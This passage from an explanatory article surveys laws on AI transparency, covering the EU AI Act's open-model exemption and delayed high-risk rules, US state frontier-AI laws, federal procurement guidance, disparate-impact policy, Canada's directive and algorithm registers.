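Developers of open models don't have to prepare the documentation if they meet certain conditions. Under the act's text, quoted by Slaughter and May, the licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that the developer must not make money from the model, for example by demanding users' data in exchange for access. Developers of open models must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

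The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the largest open models will usually have to meet the full requirements. A restrictive licence like Kimi K3's would also rule out the exemption.

The EU thus gives developers an incentive to publish weights but doesn't require them to. The exemption makes sense for a small company that can't afford lawyers. But weights don't replace the documentation, which would cover information such as the energy used in training. Although the public can study the weights of an exempt model, regulators lose a routine source of information about how the developer made it.

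### High-risk systems, now delayed

The AI Act's strictest disclosure rules apply to what it calls high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and credit. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In July the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed the rules. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

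According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. Such a system must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies it, however, if it is intended for use by public authorities. An employer could keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without these rules ever applying to it.

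Once they apply, a provider must tell its business customers how accurate the system is, including, where appropriate, its accuracy for the specific groups of people they will use it on. The provider must also put this information in documentation that regulators can inspect. Regulators can demand the source code too, but only if they need it to assess the system and tests and documents have proved insufficient. The act therefore gives some results by group to regulators and to the employer or lender using the system, but not to job applicants or borrowers. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of a decision, in addition to the data protection right at issue in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

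The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when this was strictly necessary. The EU has extended that permission to other AI systems and models. Companies must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough, and must delete the sensitive data promptly. This should make it harder to use privacy law as an excuse for not testing. But Orrick notes that the change doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

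All of these requirements might fail to cover the lender, because its formula is a logistic regression, an old statistical method. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that non-binding Commission guidelines name logistic regression as an example of something that isn't AI. A program of hand-written rules, such as BOSCO, may also fall outside the definition. Yet either kind of system can deny someone a loan or a benefit, just as a neural network can.

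### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone to kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and say how much outsiders took part. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

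New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for developers.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework, which a reader of the framework can't do.

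None of the three laws requires developers to publish weights. California's treats weights mainly as something to protect, and requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they keep unreleased weights from being stolen or altered. The laws also don't require developers to report results by group, so a company could comply while its chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. This omission is not a flaw in laws about catastrophes, but it means that a published safety framework is not evidence of fair treatment.

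The federal government may block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York has kept preparing to enforce its own.

### Federal purchases of "unbiased" AI

The US government influences AI more as a customer than through any general disclosure law. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for the agencies, issued guidance on applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

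The guidance says an agency should get, at a minimum, the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If the agency needs more, it can ask about the instructions and filters around the model and request the results of tests for bias. The guidance tells agencies to avoid requirements that would force vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. The July order had already told agencies to avoid such requirements "where practicable".

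The choice is defensible for this purpose because an agency can use paired questions to check a chatbot for political slant without its weights. But the vendor is accountable to the agency, and the guidance doesn't entitle the public to see the results. Two agencies could also test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

### The retreat from disparate impact

"Bias" in the purchasing guidance mainly means political slant. On race and sex, the federal government has moved the other way. Under the long-standing American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. A low impact ratio can therefore cause an employer legal trouble.

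In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. Supporters of these changes argue that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination.

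The retreat doesn't make disparate impact legal. Congress wrote the employment rule into statute in 1991, and workers can still sue. Derek Mobley, who says Workday's software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs, is suing the company partly on this basis. A judge let his age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. States can also enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended.

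Because workers can still sue, a company has nearly as much reason as before to keep a bad impact ratio private. But it now has less reason to calculate the ratio at all, because a federal investigator is unlikely to ask for it. The government's case against Meta, which relied partly on disparate impact, produced the most detailed group results that any advertising system has had to report. A similar federal case seems unlikely under the present policy. Rules that directly require publication, like Local Law 144, don't depend on federal enforcement.

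### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is unusual in covering both code and testing. Since 2019 it has applied to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system's likely effect on people's rights, health and finances from one to four. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more outside review.

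The department must also release custom source code that the government owns, unless the system handles highly classified or sensitive data or the access-to-information law would protect the code. The department can still buy commercial software, but it must keep the right to inspect and test the software and to let outsiders audit it. Under a rule like this, Civio would probably have got BOSCO's code without going to court, if the ministry owned the code and no exemption applied.

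Canada's directive requires a department to check its data and model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. The department must also give people a meaningful explanation when it refuses them something. The directive does not require regular publication of outcomes by group, so a Canadian could read the code that assessed her application and still not know whether the system refuses people like her more often. Because the directive is an internal government policy, it doesn't bind provinces or private companies.

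### Algorithm registers

People can ask for a system's code or results only if they know it exists, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry gives details such as the system's purpose, main users, data sources and developer.

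Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems on the register were for internal use. The register also gave little information about how much freedom staff have to overrule a system, what training they get, or what they do when its output is uncertain. These are serious gaps for someone who wants to contest a decision, because the person who could have overruled the software matters as much as the software. The researchers studied the register's descriptions and did not test the systems, so their findings don't show how well the systems work.

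Germany has no federal AI register, so Peljto and colleagues examined two public platforms that list AI projects, using a checklist drawn from a proposal for a national register. The platforms did worst on training data and risk assessments. This is partly expected, since the platforms have other purposes and follow no common standard. But the proposed register would itself include only a short description of the data, without distinguishing the data a model was trained on from the data it processes in use.

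Elsewhere, what registers disclose has depended heavily on what officials choose to include. Peljto and colleagues report that early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection. In a 2024 study of the Dutch national register, more than half of municipalities had listed nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. But filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and legal, so a register can do some good even if few citizens read it.

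The AI Act will create a public EU database of high-risk systems. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public can't see, though mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their freedom. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to drop registration for systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the member states refused, Cooley reports, so outsiders will at least be able to find those systems and question the providers' decisions. New York City has no such registration requirement for employers who decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them.

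### Public weights and results by group

None of these laws requires a company to make its weights public. The AI Act comes closest, by offering lighter duties to companies that do, while the American federal guidance leans against disclosure. Regulators can sometimes get deeper access. For example, the AI Office can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when it needs to investigate.

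Requirements to disclose results by group are more common but scattered. Local Law 144 makes employers publish selection rates by sex and race, and the DSA makes large platforms publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each language. The AI Act requires figures for particular groups, but only business customers and regulators will receive them. No law in the table makes a chatbot developer publish how its answers or their effects differ between groups of users.

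The strongest American example, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, is much older than any of these laws and doesn't mention AI. It requires most mortgage lenders to record the outcome of each application and, since 1990, the applicant's race, sex and income. The records are public, with some changes to protect privacy, so anyone can calculate a lender's approval rates, whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decisions.

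The public version leaves out credit scores, which regulators can see. An outsider can therefore show that a lender refuses Black applicants more often, but can't fully test whether the gap remains among people with similar credit histories. The act also covers only home loans, so someone who is refused a car loan has no such figures.
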